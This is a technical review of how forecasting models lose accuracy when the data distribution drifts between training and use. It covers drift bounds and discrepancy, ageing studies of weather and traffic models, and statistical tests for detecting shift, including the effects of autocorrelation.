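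In *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996), Barve and Long showed how slowly a distribution must drift for a learner to stay within ε of the best classifier's error rate. The drift rate Δ must be no larger than about ε³/v, and a Δ only slightly smaller is enough. Here v is the VC dimension of the set of candidate classifiers, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Halving ε therefore requires the distribution to drift eight times more slowly.

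The cube comes from choosing how many recent examples to train on. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, explain that training on the last m examples gives a statistical error of about √(v/m) and a drift error of about m·Δ. The two errors are equal when m is about (v/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is then about (v·Δ)^(1/3). With v = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window has about 4,600 examples and the error is about 0.05, ignoring constant factors.

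Total variation is often too strict a measure. It counts every change in the data, including changes that make no difference to any of the candidate models. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, therefore use the discrepancy, which compares two distributions P and Q by the models' losses:

disc(P, Q) = the maximum over h in H of |L_P(h) − L_Q(h)|.

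Here H is the set of candidate models, and L_P(h) is the expected loss of model h on data from P. The discrepancy is thus the largest change in expected loss that any candidate would experience in going from P to Q. (Strictly, it is a supremum, since no single model need attain it.)

Their main bound holds for any test distribution, so we can place that distribution g steps after the last of T training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies

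L_(T+g)(h) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t L(h(x_t), y_t) + 2R_T + (1/T) Σ_t disc(D_t, D_(T+g)) + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2T)).

The left side is the model's expected loss at the time of use. The sums on the right run over the training examples t = 1, …, T. The first term is the average training loss, where L(h(x_t), y_t) is the loss on example t, with input x_t and label y_t. R_T is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the candidate models' losses can match random plus and minus signs, and so how easily the models can fit noise. D_t is the distribution of example t, and D_(T+g) is the distribution at the time of use. M is the largest possible loss, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

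More data reduces the last term. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.039 for 1,000 examples and 0.004 for 100,000. R_T usually shrinks at a similar rate. The average discrepancy instead tends to grow as the training set reaches further back. If consecutive distributions differ by at most Δ in discrepancy, the average over a window of m examples is at most Δ(g + (m − 1)/2). The factor g + (m − 1)/2 is the same average lag as in the moving-level example, but here it is not squared.

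The missing square affects the choice of window. In the bound, a gap adds g·Δ regardless of m, so the same window gives the lowest bound at every gap. In the moving-level example, however, the best window shrank from 27 values to 10 as the gap grew, so the window that minimises the bound need not minimise the error.

The bound above also assumes that the examples are independent, which neighbouring windows of a time series are not. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* drops this assumption and allows any dependence between observations, any forecast distance and any weights q_t on the training examples. Its discrepancy compares expected losses given the history up to each point. A random walk keeps spreading out, but this discrepancy is zero if every candidate model predicts the last value plus some constant, because each model's expected loss given the history is then the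 same at every step. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is 1/Σ q_t² when the weights add up to 1.

### Why discrepancy depends on the models and the loss

In the earlier example, y = b·x + noise, suppose that b rises from 1 to 1.1 and the candidate models predict a·x for some a between −2 and 2. A model's expected squared error is σ² + (b − a)², so the error changes most for the model with a = −2, rising from σ² + 9 to σ² + 9.61. The discrepancy is therefore 0.61. If the candidates include only values of a between 0.9 and 1.1, the discrepancy is 0.03. The data are the same in both cases, but the second set excludes the bad models whose losses change most.

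The frozen model's actual excess error is 0.1², or 0.01. If b had risen by only 0.01, the excess error would be a hundred times smaller, but the discrepancy would be only about ten times smaller. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Brock and Nagler (2026) prove that, in linear regression generally, the loss from a small movement of the best model is proportional to the square of the movement, while the discrepancy is proportional to the movement itself. They then compare the training windows that the two measures imply when the drift is smooth. If a steady drift becomes a hundred times slower, the squared term allows a window about 22 times as long, but the discrepancy allows one only ten times as long, so a forecaster who relied on the discrepancy would throw away useful data.

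Discrepancy can also be large when the best model stays the same. If the noise variance in the example increases from 1 to 2, every candidate's expected squared error rises by 1. The discrepancy is therefore 1, but the frozen model still has no excess error. Brock and Nagler show that changes in the inputs alone can also produce a positive discrepancy without changing the best linear model.

The discrepancy also depends on the choice of loss. The expected squared error of a linear model depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the data. *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mariet, 2018) shows that if these stay constant, the discrepancy for linear models is zero, even if extreme values become more common. With absolute error, the same change could produce a positive discrepancy.

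### What past data can reveal about the gap

To use such a bound, a forecaster needs a value for the discrepancy between the training data and data that don't exist yet. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* splits this discrepancy into two parts. The first is the difference between the weighted training data and the most recent s observations, which the forecaster can estimate from available data. The second is the difference between those s observations and the future data. It can't be estimated from past data, so the method has to assume that it is small. This second part spans the whole gap, so it grows as the gap gets longer.

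Even the first part is hard to measure if each distribution supplies only one observation. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) notes that the drift error is then impossible to estimate. Mazzetto and Upfal showed how to choose a good window without estimating the drift error. Their algorithm starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window. Each time, it compares every candidate model's average loss over the last r examples with its average loss over the last 2r. When the two differ by more than sampling noise could explain, it stops and keeps the last r. Apart from a constant factor and a very small extra term, the guarantee is as good as the best one possible with advance knowledge of the drift. The guarantee requires independent examples, though, and it applies to the distribution at the end of training, not at the end of a gap.

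Unlabelled inputs from the gap can help with part of the problem. Mohri and Muñoz Medina define a second discrepancy that needs only inputs, because it compares the candidates' predictions with one another instead of with the labels. It can detect that the inputs have moved into a region where the candidates disagree, but not concept drift. For example, it is zero when b rises from 1 to 1.1 and the inputs stay the same. Kuznetsov and Mariet bound the full discrepancy using a version that needs no test labels, but their inequality also includes the expected loss of some model on the future data, which requires labels to measure.

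A high bound is not evidence that a model will fail. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022) derive a similar bound for forecasting physical systems in *Data Augmentation vs. Equivariant Networks* and acknowledge that upper bounds can be arbitrarily loose in practice. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* notes that some bounds also require mixing coefficients, which measure how quickly a series' dependence on its past weakens and are difficult to estimate.

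A low error bound is only as reliable as its assumption about the gap. In an earlier paper, *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026), Brock and Nagler call learning from the past "hopeless without further assumptions", because the next distribution may be unrelated to the previous ones. Even a long history without breaks offers limited reassurance. If the chance of a break were 1 percent per step, a series would still go 300 steps without one about 5 percent of the time, so 300 such steps don't firmly rule out that rate. At that rate, a gap of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of containing a break, and the history contains no information about how large the break would be.

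## How fast real forecasting models lose accuracy

Researchers measure the effect of a gap by training a model on data up to some past date, freezing it, and testing it on later data already on record. These tests can't show how a future gap will affect accuracy. The measured loss of accuracy varies widely. One weather model was still competitive three years after its training data ended, while most traffic models frozen after their first year had around twice the error of retrained ones.

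A model's error can also rise because the later period is harder to predict. Testing an old model and a new one on the same days is the clearest way to rule this out. Some researchers do this, while others compare a model's later performance with its earlier performance, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Ageing curves for 128 pairs of model and dataset

Vela and colleagues ran the first broad test. Their 32 datasets cover next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 large US companies. On each dataset they trained four standard types of model: ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients; a random forest, which averages many decision trees; gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the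 remaining errors; and a neural network.

For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each had a random date t₀, a year of training data ending then, and a random model age a. The result was a relative error,

E_rel(a) = MSE(t₀ + a) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error and the denominator comes from a test set from the time of training. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. Plotting all the results against age gave an ageing curve for the pair, with moving lines for the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

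The researchers kept only model-dataset pairs in which the model explained roughly 70 to 90 percent of the target's variance when it was new. They also excluded datasets with missing values or abrupt changes in the target, so the experiment doesn't show how models perform after breaks such as the lockdowns of 2020.

Even so, they found degradation in 91 percent of the pairs, or about 116 of the 128. In some pairs the error rose gradually, no faster than in proportion to the model's age, and occasionally fell again. In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. In a third group the median error hardly changed but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened, so the typical model remained accurate but the error of any particular model became less certain.

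The paper doesn't state how large an increase in error counted as degradation, so the 91 percent may include many small losses. The pairs are also far from independent. The Basel data run from 2010 to 2020, which allows only about eleven non-overlapping training years, regardless of how many simulations use them. The stocks are exposed to the same market, and the US airports are affected by the same storms and airline networks.

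Part of the measured ageing may come from the way relative error is calculated. Suppose a stock's price typically changes by 1 percent a day and rises from 100 to 200. The best simple forecast, the last price, is typically off by 1 at the start and 2 at the end. Its squared error quadruples, giving a relative error of 4, even though a new model would do no better. If errors are in dollars, a 41 percent price rise is enough to double the squared error, the point at which Vela and colleagues stop counting a model as accurate.

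Seasons can distort the ratio too. Suppose every model, whatever its age, has a squared error of 1 in summer and 2 in winter. Six months after deployment, the relative error is 2 for models deployed in summer and 0.5 for those deployed in winter, so the average is 1.25 and the percentiles are far apart. After twelve months, every ratio is back to 1. The curve rises and falls every year, and its spread widens and narrows, even though the models' age has no effect on their error.

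Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in the errors for flights and patients, even though the forecasts typically looked less than an hour ahead and the data showed no obvious seasons. They attribute the cycles to hidden seasonal variables, but the cycles could also arise because some seasons are harder to predict than others. Their weather results are better evidence of a real seasonal effect. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a more periodic error, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year. The first network had to extrapolate to seasons missing from its training data, and its inputs resembled that data again only when the training season returned.

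### Whether ageing is different from drift

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is distinct from drift in the data, which can trigger it but not entirely explain it. Their main evidence is that, with the same training and test data, a ridge regression stayed accurate for several years while a neural network was accurate for a year and then failed. They add that choosing deployment dates at random minimises the effect of drift, and that a model's settings, or even its random seed, can change how it ages.

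The definition of expected error rules out the strong version of this claim. For a frozen model f, the expected error at time t is

E_t(f) = Σ P_t(x, y) × L(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all combinations of input x and label y, and L is the loss. The model and the loss stay the same over time, so the expected error can change only if the joint distribution P_t changes. Individual test results also vary by chance, but chance alone doesn't produce a steady trend across thousands of simulations.

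Choosing deployment dates at random doesn't remove drift, because a model used one year after its training data ends is subject to a year of drift whatever the date. For instance, if the true coefficient follows a random walk, the expected excess error after g steps is the same from every starting point. Averaging over many dates reduces the influence of any one unusual event, but the average effect of drift over a gap of that length remains.

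This difference between the two models is expected when an ordinary shift is combined with a misspecified model. Suppose a daily series peaks every July, and each peak is a little higher than the last. The best forecast for tomorrow is today's value plus a small seasonal correction. A linear model can apply this rule to values it has never seen. A random forest can't predict a value above its highest training label. If its training data end in August, it may work well until the following July and then fail, because the new peak is higher than any value it was trained on. A neural network can predict higher values, but its training data barely constrain those predictions. Two networks trained with different random seeds can agree closely on familiar inputs but give very different forecasts for unfamiliar ones.

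In this example, a slow rise in the data is enough to reproduce the sudden failure, the difference between models and the effect of the random seed. It doesn't prove that this happened in the actual datasets. To show that, one would have to check whether the network failed on inputs outside its training range.

The researchers refitted a ridge regression that predicts patients' waiting times on a moving three-month window. The contributions of the patients' average age and gender changed size over time and sometimes changed sign. If those changes are real, they are concept drift, even though the data were selected for having no abrupt changes in the target. Some of the changes may be estimation noise, since coefficients fitted to three months of correlated variables can be unstable even if the true relationship is constant.

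Vela and colleagues are still right on the practical point that users can't tell which model will fail from an alarm that measures only how far the data have moved. The same shift may ruin one model's accuracy without harming another's.

### A weather model several years after training

In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) compared old and new models on the same test year. GraphCast is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. It then uses its own predictions as inputs to forecast up to ten days ahead. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

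The researchers trained four versions on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and tested all four on 2021. The versions were three, two, one and zero years old when the test year began. Each received current weather as input, so the forecast lead was zero and only the parameters were out of date. The main measure was the error in geopotential at 500 hectopascals, which describes the large-scale pattern of pressure several kilometres up.

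The oldest version was still competitive with HRES, the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The version trained on data through 2020 was more accurate. Lam and colleagues speculate that newer data let the model capture recent weather trends, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Such a model could plausibly lose accuracy slowly, because the physical laws governing the atmosphere don't change, but GraphCast's inputs leave out some things that influence the weather. In *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis*, Subich (2025) mentions ocean temperature, sea ice and land use, and notes that the model doesn't receive the year either. Slow changes in these hidden variables can change the best rule for turning the model's inputs into a forecast.

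The newer versions may also have done better because they had more training data, although 42 years is only 8 percent more than 39. Another possible reason is that the added years had better data. Subich points out that the observations behind ERA5 have improved over time, so the early years reflect more of the physical model and less of the real atmosphere. Extending the training period can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of more recent data. Sliding the whole period forward by three years would keep the amount of data constant, but it would still replace poorly observed years with well-observed ones.

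Subich, who works at Canada's weather service, mainly wanted to adapt GraphCast to the service's data. As a control, he further trained the published version, whose training data end in 2017, on ERA5 data from July 2019 to December 2021. He then compared the versions on 2023, five to six years after the original's training data end. The further training was done in stages, each with longer forecasts than the last. The table gives the errors in 500-hectopascal geopotential after the final two stages.

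| Days ahead | Original | After training on 2-day forecasts | After training on 3-day forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.69 | 43.20 | 43.52 |
| 5 | 305.74 | 298.11 | 307.27 |
| 10 | 745.49 | 783.79 | 809.93 |

At one day ahead, recent data reduced the error by about 9 percent. The last column is the fairer comparison, because the original training also ended with three-day forecasts. There, the gain disappears at five days, and the error is about 9 percent higher at ten. Subich suggests overfitting as a cause, since the tuned versions did much better within their training period than after it. Two and a half years of weather may be too little for the model to learn from without losing some of what it had learned from the previous 39.

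The tuned versions were no more accurate than the original model on the years just before the tuning data began. Subich treats this as weak evidence that better observations matter, because a model that has learned to use newer kinds of observation gains nothing on data without them. But recency could also explain the result. In 2018 the original model was at most a year past its training data, so tuning had little lost accuracy to restore.

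In the same experiments, changing the source of the input data reduced accuracy much more than several years of ageing did. When the original GraphCast received its starting conditions from the Canadian system instead of ERA5, its one-day error in 2023 was 83.54 instead of 47.69, an increase of 75 percent. Each figure measures error against the record of the system that supplied the starting conditions. The two systems' descriptions of the atmosphere differ systematically, especially in stratospheric humidity. Further training on Canadian data reduced the error to about 51.

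In *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset (1979–2024)*, Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran GraphCast on daily data for the whole period and report that its two-day error had no significant trend from 1980 to 2023. This is weak evidence that the model stays accurate after its training period, because by their account the training data ran to 2019, so only four of those 44 years were new to it. They used the operational version, which according to Subich was trained further on data up to 2021, and this would leave only two new years. Better observations could also have lowered the error in recent years and hidden an increase caused by the growing gap from the training data.

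### Traffic models frozen after their first year

In their 2026 benchmark, Yin and colleagues tested models much longer after training. The task was to predict the next hour of traffic at Californian road sensors from the previous hour. For each year and district, they took the first 31 days on record, using the first 60 percent for training and the last 20 percent for testing. They trained one model only on the sample from a district's first year and left it unchanged for up to 26 years. They trained another model of the same design from scratch on each year's sample. Both models had less than three weeks of training data and were tested on the same days. Because nearly all the tests fall in the same part of the year, season can explain little of the difference in accuracy.

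The frozen model did worse in all nine districts, but by widely varying amounts. The table lists mean absolute errors for five of the districts, in vehicles per five minutes, averaged over all years.

| District | Sensors in first and last year | Frozen | Retrained yearly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS12 | 1,783 and 2,587 | 19.84 | 15.88 | 1.2 |
| PEMS08 | 262 and 2,074 | 27.93 | 15.55 | 1.8 |
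| PEMS07 | 3,215 and 4,888 | 39.96 | 18.31 | 2.2 |
| PEMS05 | 6 and 572 | 27.44 | 11.92 | 2.3 |
| PEMS10 | 45 and 1,396 | 61.01 | 12.08 | 5.1 |

In PEMS12, a model trained on less than three weeks of data from 2002 had an average error through 2025 only 25 percent higher than that of its yearly replacements. In PEMS10, the frozen model's error was five times that of its replacements, partly because it was trained on 45 sensors and later had to forecast for more than a thousand others. PEMS07 is better evidence of the effect of age because its network was already large at the start and grew by only about half. The frozen model's error there was still more than twice that of its replacements.

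The first year's data could also be poor. In PEMS04, which began with 1,266 sensors, only 16 percent of the possible test values for 2002 were valid. The frozen model's average error there was 42.1, compared with 22.1 for the retrained one. Even repeating the last reading for the whole hour was more accurate than the frozen model, with an error of 27.7.

Judging by the published averages, much of the gap between the frozen and retrained models was already present in the earlier years. In PEMS04, the frozen model's error averaged 44.8 over 2018–2025, which implies an average of 40.7 over 2002–2017. The gap grew from 17.2 in the earlier period to 25.8 in the later one, a factor of 1.5. If it had grown in proportion to the model's age, the factor would have been 2.6. In PEMS05, the factor was 1.2 instead of about 2.8. The frozen models may have lost accuracy quickly and then levelled off, or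 they may have been poor from the beginning because of sparse data.

Old training data still helped somewhat in these tests. In all nine districts, a model that started each year from the previous year's parameters and trained further had a lower average error than one that started from scratch. The improvement over 2018–2025 was between 3 and 5 percent.

### Traffic forecasts with a lead of one to two years

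A long forecast lead is harder to overcome than a high model age, because the inputs are old as well. *XXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, tested 13 models on traffic forecasts with leads of 1, 1.5 and 2 years. Each model received 96 consecutive readings and predicted up to 336 readings, starting after the lead. The researchers trained a separate model for each lead, so a model could learn, for example, how much traffic usually grows in two years.

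Errors do not rise with the lead on every dataset. The table shows the squared errors of MICN, a neural network that combines short-term and long-term patterns, for the first 96 predicted readings. The last column counts all the models whose error was higher at two years than at one. Three of the datasets come from Californian districts, and tfNSW comes from New South Wales.

| Dataset | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years | Models with a higher error at 2 years than at 1 |
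|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.514 | 0.839 | 1.359 | 12 of 13 |
| PEMS04 | 0.721 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 6 of 13 |
| PEMS08 | 1.556 | 1.034 | 1.030 | 3 of 12 |
| tfNSW | 1.219 | 1.204 | 1.033 | 1 of 13 |

Only PEMS03 has the expected pattern. A flat curve between one and two years would not be surprising, because the error may already have levelled off within the first year if traffic fluctuates around a stable seasonal average. This doesn't explain why most errors decreased on PEMS08 and tfNSW.

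Season might explain some of the results. With a lead of 1 or 2 years, the inputs and the values to be predicted come from the same time of year, while a lead of 1.5 years puts them in opposite seasons. On tfNSW, 10 of the 13 models had their highest error at 1.5 years, which fits this explanation. But the same was true of only 4 of 13 models on PEMS03, 5 of 13 on PEMS04 and 1 of 12 on PEMS08. The researchers didn't test the effect of season.

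Each lead was also tested on a different and fairly short period because, according to Yin and colleagues, the earlier experiments used only the first tenth of the test examples, in time order. PEMS03 runs from March 2001 to March 2024, and the last 20 percent served as test data. If the split followed the calendar, the test inputs began around August 2019, and the target values began around August 2020 for the one-year lead, February 2021 for 1.5 years and August 2021 for two years. The pandemic was at a different stage each time, so the rise in error on PEMS03 may reflect its effect on traffic more than the length of the lead.

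Some of the published numbers are also wrong. For one model on PEMS04, the paper gives a mean squared error of 0.231 and a mean absolute error of 0.963. These can't both be right, because the mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is 0.927 here. On PEMS08, two different models have identical errors at the two-year lead for all three forecast lengths. On PEMS03, one model has the same errors at 1 year as at 1.5 years for the two longer forecast lengths. Small differences between leads are therefore not very reliable.

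The experiment also has no run with a lead of zero, so it can't show how much accuracy models lose over the first year of lead. The nearest comparison is a separate test on hourly averages from the same sensors, without a lead. On PEMS03, the simple linear model DLinear had a squared error of 0.159 in that test, compared with 1.500 at a lead of one year. This difference suggests that most of the loss occurs within the first year, but the tests also differ in how the data were averaged and split. A better experiment would keep the predicted dates fixed and move only the inputs back in time, starting from a lead of zero, so that neither season nor the pandemic could explain differences in error between leads.

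## Detecting a shift between training and test periods

The traffic and weather experiments measured lost accuracy afterwards, when every label was available. A forecaster using a model during a gap gets new inputs immediately but may wait months for their labels. Some detectors therefore compare only the inputs from the two periods, while others wait for labels and monitor the model's errors.

### Tests that compare inputs

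A two-sample test measures how much a sample of inputs from before the gap differs from a sample from after it. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. At a significance level of 5 percent, a p-value below 0.05 counts as an alarm, so a valid test gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the cases in which nothing has changed.

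The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one variable at a time. For every value z, it compares the share of old observations at or below z with the share of new ones. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 30 percent of the old temperatures are at or below 10 degrees but 45 percent of the new ones are, the statistic is at least 0.15. With 1,000 independent observations in each sample, a statistic above about 0.06 is significant at the 5 percent level.

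Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all variables together, so it can detect a change in how they relate to one another even if each variable's own distribution stays the same. It uses a kernel, a function k that is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new),

where each average runs over pairs of different observations. If nothing has changed, an old and a new observation are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. To obtain a p-value, the analyst pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them again at random and recalculates the statistic, usually hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the original.

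A third method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The analyst labels each old observation 0 and each new one 1, trains the classifier on half of the data and measures its accuracy on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new observations and no shift, the classifier does no better than chance on average. According to *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), its accuracy on n held-out observations in that case approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For n = 1,000, an accuracy above 52.6 percent is significant at the 5 percent level.

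Competitors in machine-learning contests train a classifier to tell training data from test data, a method they call adversarial validation. *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (Pan, Pham and colleagues, 2020) describes how Uber used it on models that choose which customers receive a promotion. Pan and colleagues measured the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random new observation higher than a random old one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then ranked the variables by how much the classifier relied on them, which shows which variables differ most between the periods. The AUC was 1.00 on Uber's data and between 0.98 and 1.00 on six of seven public datasets. Such scores are easy to reach with data in time order, because a date or a running total of past purchases can separate the periods perfectly,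 even if the shift doesn't harm the model.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the three methods on images to which they had applied artificial shifts, such as added noise, rotation or the removal of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected, by number of new images. It uses the best versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which ran on the outputs of an image classifier, and of MMD, which ran on images compressed by an untrained neural network.

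| New images | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

The old-or-new classifier needs more data because it must learn the difference from only half of the sample. MMD compares every pair of observations, which takes a lot of computation for large samples.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from angles of 0 to 175 degrees and the new ones from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected the difference, but the image classifier remained as accurate as before.

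### A change that inputs can't reveal

A test that looks only at the inputs can also miss a harmful shift, which is worse than flagging a harmless one. Suppose that x is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that y equals x 90 percent of the time before the gap but only 10 percent of the time after it. The error rate of a model that learned to predict y = x rises from 10 percent to 90 percent. The inputs have the same distribution in both periods, so no input-only test can detect the shift better than chance, however much data it receives. Testing the model's predictions doesn't help either, because they depend only on the inputs and so also have the same distribution in both periods.

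A test on the labels alone would also fail, since y is 0 or 1 with equal chance in both periods. Only the pairing of x and y has changed, with both being 0 in 45 percent of cases before the gap and in 5 percent after it. A test on the pairs needs very little data. If the error rate were still 10 percent, ten labelled examples would contain five or more errors less than 0.2 percent of the time. After the change, the expected number is nine.

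This limitation is less severe in plain forecasting, where the labels soon become inputs. If the coefficient linking each value to the next flips from 0.8 to −0.8, a test on pairs of neighbouring values can detect the change, even though a test on single values cannot. The limitation matters most when the label is a separate measurement, such as a laboratory assay or a confirmed fraud.

### Monitoring forecast errors

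Once labels arrive, the simplest approach is to monitor the model's errors. A single large error is weak evidence, so the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up many small excesses. Let z_t be the size of the error at step t, after subtracting its normal average and dividing by its normal standard deviation. The test starts from S_0 = 0 and calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k),

with an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards as long as errors are normal, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. With k = 1/2 and h = 5, false alarms come about once every 930 steps if the z_t are independent and normally distributed. If the average error rises by one standard deviation, the sum climbs by half a unit per step and reaches the threshold after roughly ten steps.

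*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the test to errors in predicting vehicles' paths. At each step, it adds the logarithm of a ratio, the error's probability after a shift divided by its probability without one. For normally distributed errors and a shift of one standard deviation, this logarithm equals z_t − 1/2, which explains the choice of k.

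A running sum without the reset at zero accumulates noise throughout monitoring, so its alarm threshold must keep rising. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) therefore recommends the version with the reset, whose detection speed should depend less on when the change occurs. Every version needs labels, so a label delay of d steps delays every alarm by d steps.

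CUSUM needs to know what normal errors look like. An adaptive window instead compares the errors with one another. The best-known method, ADWIN, keeps a growing window of recent errors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and tries every way of cutting it into an older part with n₀ errors and a newer part with n₁. It discards the older part if the two averages differ by more than

√( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2 ),

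where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. With 900 old errors, 100 new ones and δ = 0.05, the averages must differ by 0.25. A jump from 10 to 90 percent would exceed the limit after about nine new labels, while a slow rise by a few percentage points could take thousands. Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling window relies on a similar comparison, but it compares the losses of all candidate models instead of one.

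*Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares the mean loss over a recent window of fixed length with the mean of all losses since the last reset, and retrains the model when the difference is large. As printed, the formula divides this difference by σ/√|B|, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses and |B| is the number of losses since the reset, but the mean of a short window varies much more than that. With 1,000 independent losses and a window of 100, chance alone would push the score above 2 about a quarter of the time, compared with 2 percent for a proper z-score.

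All these methods detect larger errors, but retraining won't help if only the noise has grown. The forecaster can tell an outdated model from noisier data by training a second model on recent labels and comparing both models on the same later days.

### Residuals grouped by context

A residual is the difference between a prediction and its label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, observed that a model's residuals can average zero over a whole dataset but be consistently too high or too low within a context, such as one week of the year. Their detector measures how much the context reveals about the residuals:

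1. Run the trained model over its training data and record the residuals.
2. Group the residuals by context. The researchers used either the phase of the main cycle or five consecutive stretches of the training period.
3. Calculate the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for each group c, and μ and σ for all residuals together.
4. Calculate how far each group's normal distribution is from the overall one, and average the results, weighting each group by its size.

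The distance in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two normal distributions is

ln(σ/σ_c) + (σ_c² + (μ_c − μ)²)/(2σ²) − 1/2.

A score of zero means the residuals look the same in every context. Chen and colleagues treated a score above 10^(−3.2), or about 0.0006, as a strong shift. This threshold is sensitive, since two equally common contexts reach it when their average residuals are only 0.036 standard deviations from the overall mean, one above and one below.

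In tests of seven forecasting models on eight datasets, the threshold applied to cycle phases correctly predicted for 50 of the 56 model-dataset pairs (89.3 percent) whether the paper's own adaptation method would reduce mean absolute error by more than 1 percent. This figure may be too high if the threshold was chosen using the same pairs. It also measures how well the threshold predicts a benefit from adaptation, which is different from detecting a known shift. The score for consecutive stretches of time, which is closer to a measure of drift, explained the improvements less well than the score for cycle phases.

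Chen and colleagues computed the score once, on training data, so they did not use it to detect a shift in a new period. It could be used that way once labels exist from both before and after the gap, by treating the two periods as the two contexts. In the example with x and y, the average residual is zero in both periods, but the variance rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The score is 0.26, about 400 times the threshold.

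### False alarms from autocorrelation

The tests above assume independent observations, and neighbouring values of a time series are usually correlated. Suppose the correlation between values k steps apart is ρ^k. For estimating a mean, n such values carry about as much information as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 values are worth about 53. The standard error of their mean is 4.4 times as large as the usual formula gives, so a test that compares two such means at the 5 percent level would give a false alarm about 65 percent of the time.

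Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, found similar rates for MMD. They compared samples from identical distributions, using shuffling to set a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The actual rate was 4 percent for independent observations, 68 percent when both samples came from a Gibbs sampler (an algorithm in which each random draw depends on the one before), and over 96 percent for synthetic sounds. Shuffling causes these false alarms because it destroys the correlation between neighbouring observations, so the shuffled samples differ from each other less than two real stretches of the series would.

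One correction is to shuffle whole blocks of consecutive values, which keeps the correlation within each block. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) does this to test whether two series are related, and its false-alarm rate was close to the intended rate for autoregressive series of only 70 values. Chwialkowski and colleagues instead kept the data in order and multiplied each observation's contribution to the statistic by a random number that changes slowly over time. This "wild bootstrap" reduced false alarms to 6–11 percent for the Gibbs sampler and 11–15 percent for the sounds, still above the intended 5 percent.

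Blocks must be longer than the time over which observations stay correlated. This is a problem when the series has an annual cycle, because a few years of data contain only a few independent years. Any test will also find that July differs from January. Comparing the new months with the same months of earlier years avoids that false alarm, but there are still only a few independent years to compare.

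Autocorrelation affects CUSUM as well, since one random disturbance that fades slowly can produce a run of high values without any shift. In one simulation in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), an uncorrected detector "always alarms" once the noise is autocorrelated. Even a perfect model can have correlated forecast errors, because day-long forecasts made an hour apart cover mostly the same hours.

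A common remedy is prewhitening, which means fitting an autoregression and subtracting from each value the part that earlier values predict. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, point out that this also changes the shape of the shift. With ρ = 0.9, a lasting jump of 1 appears as 1 at the first step but only 0.1 afterwards. They test for this pattern and set the threshold by simulating series without a change, re-estimating the autoregression each time so that the threshold also allows for estimation error.

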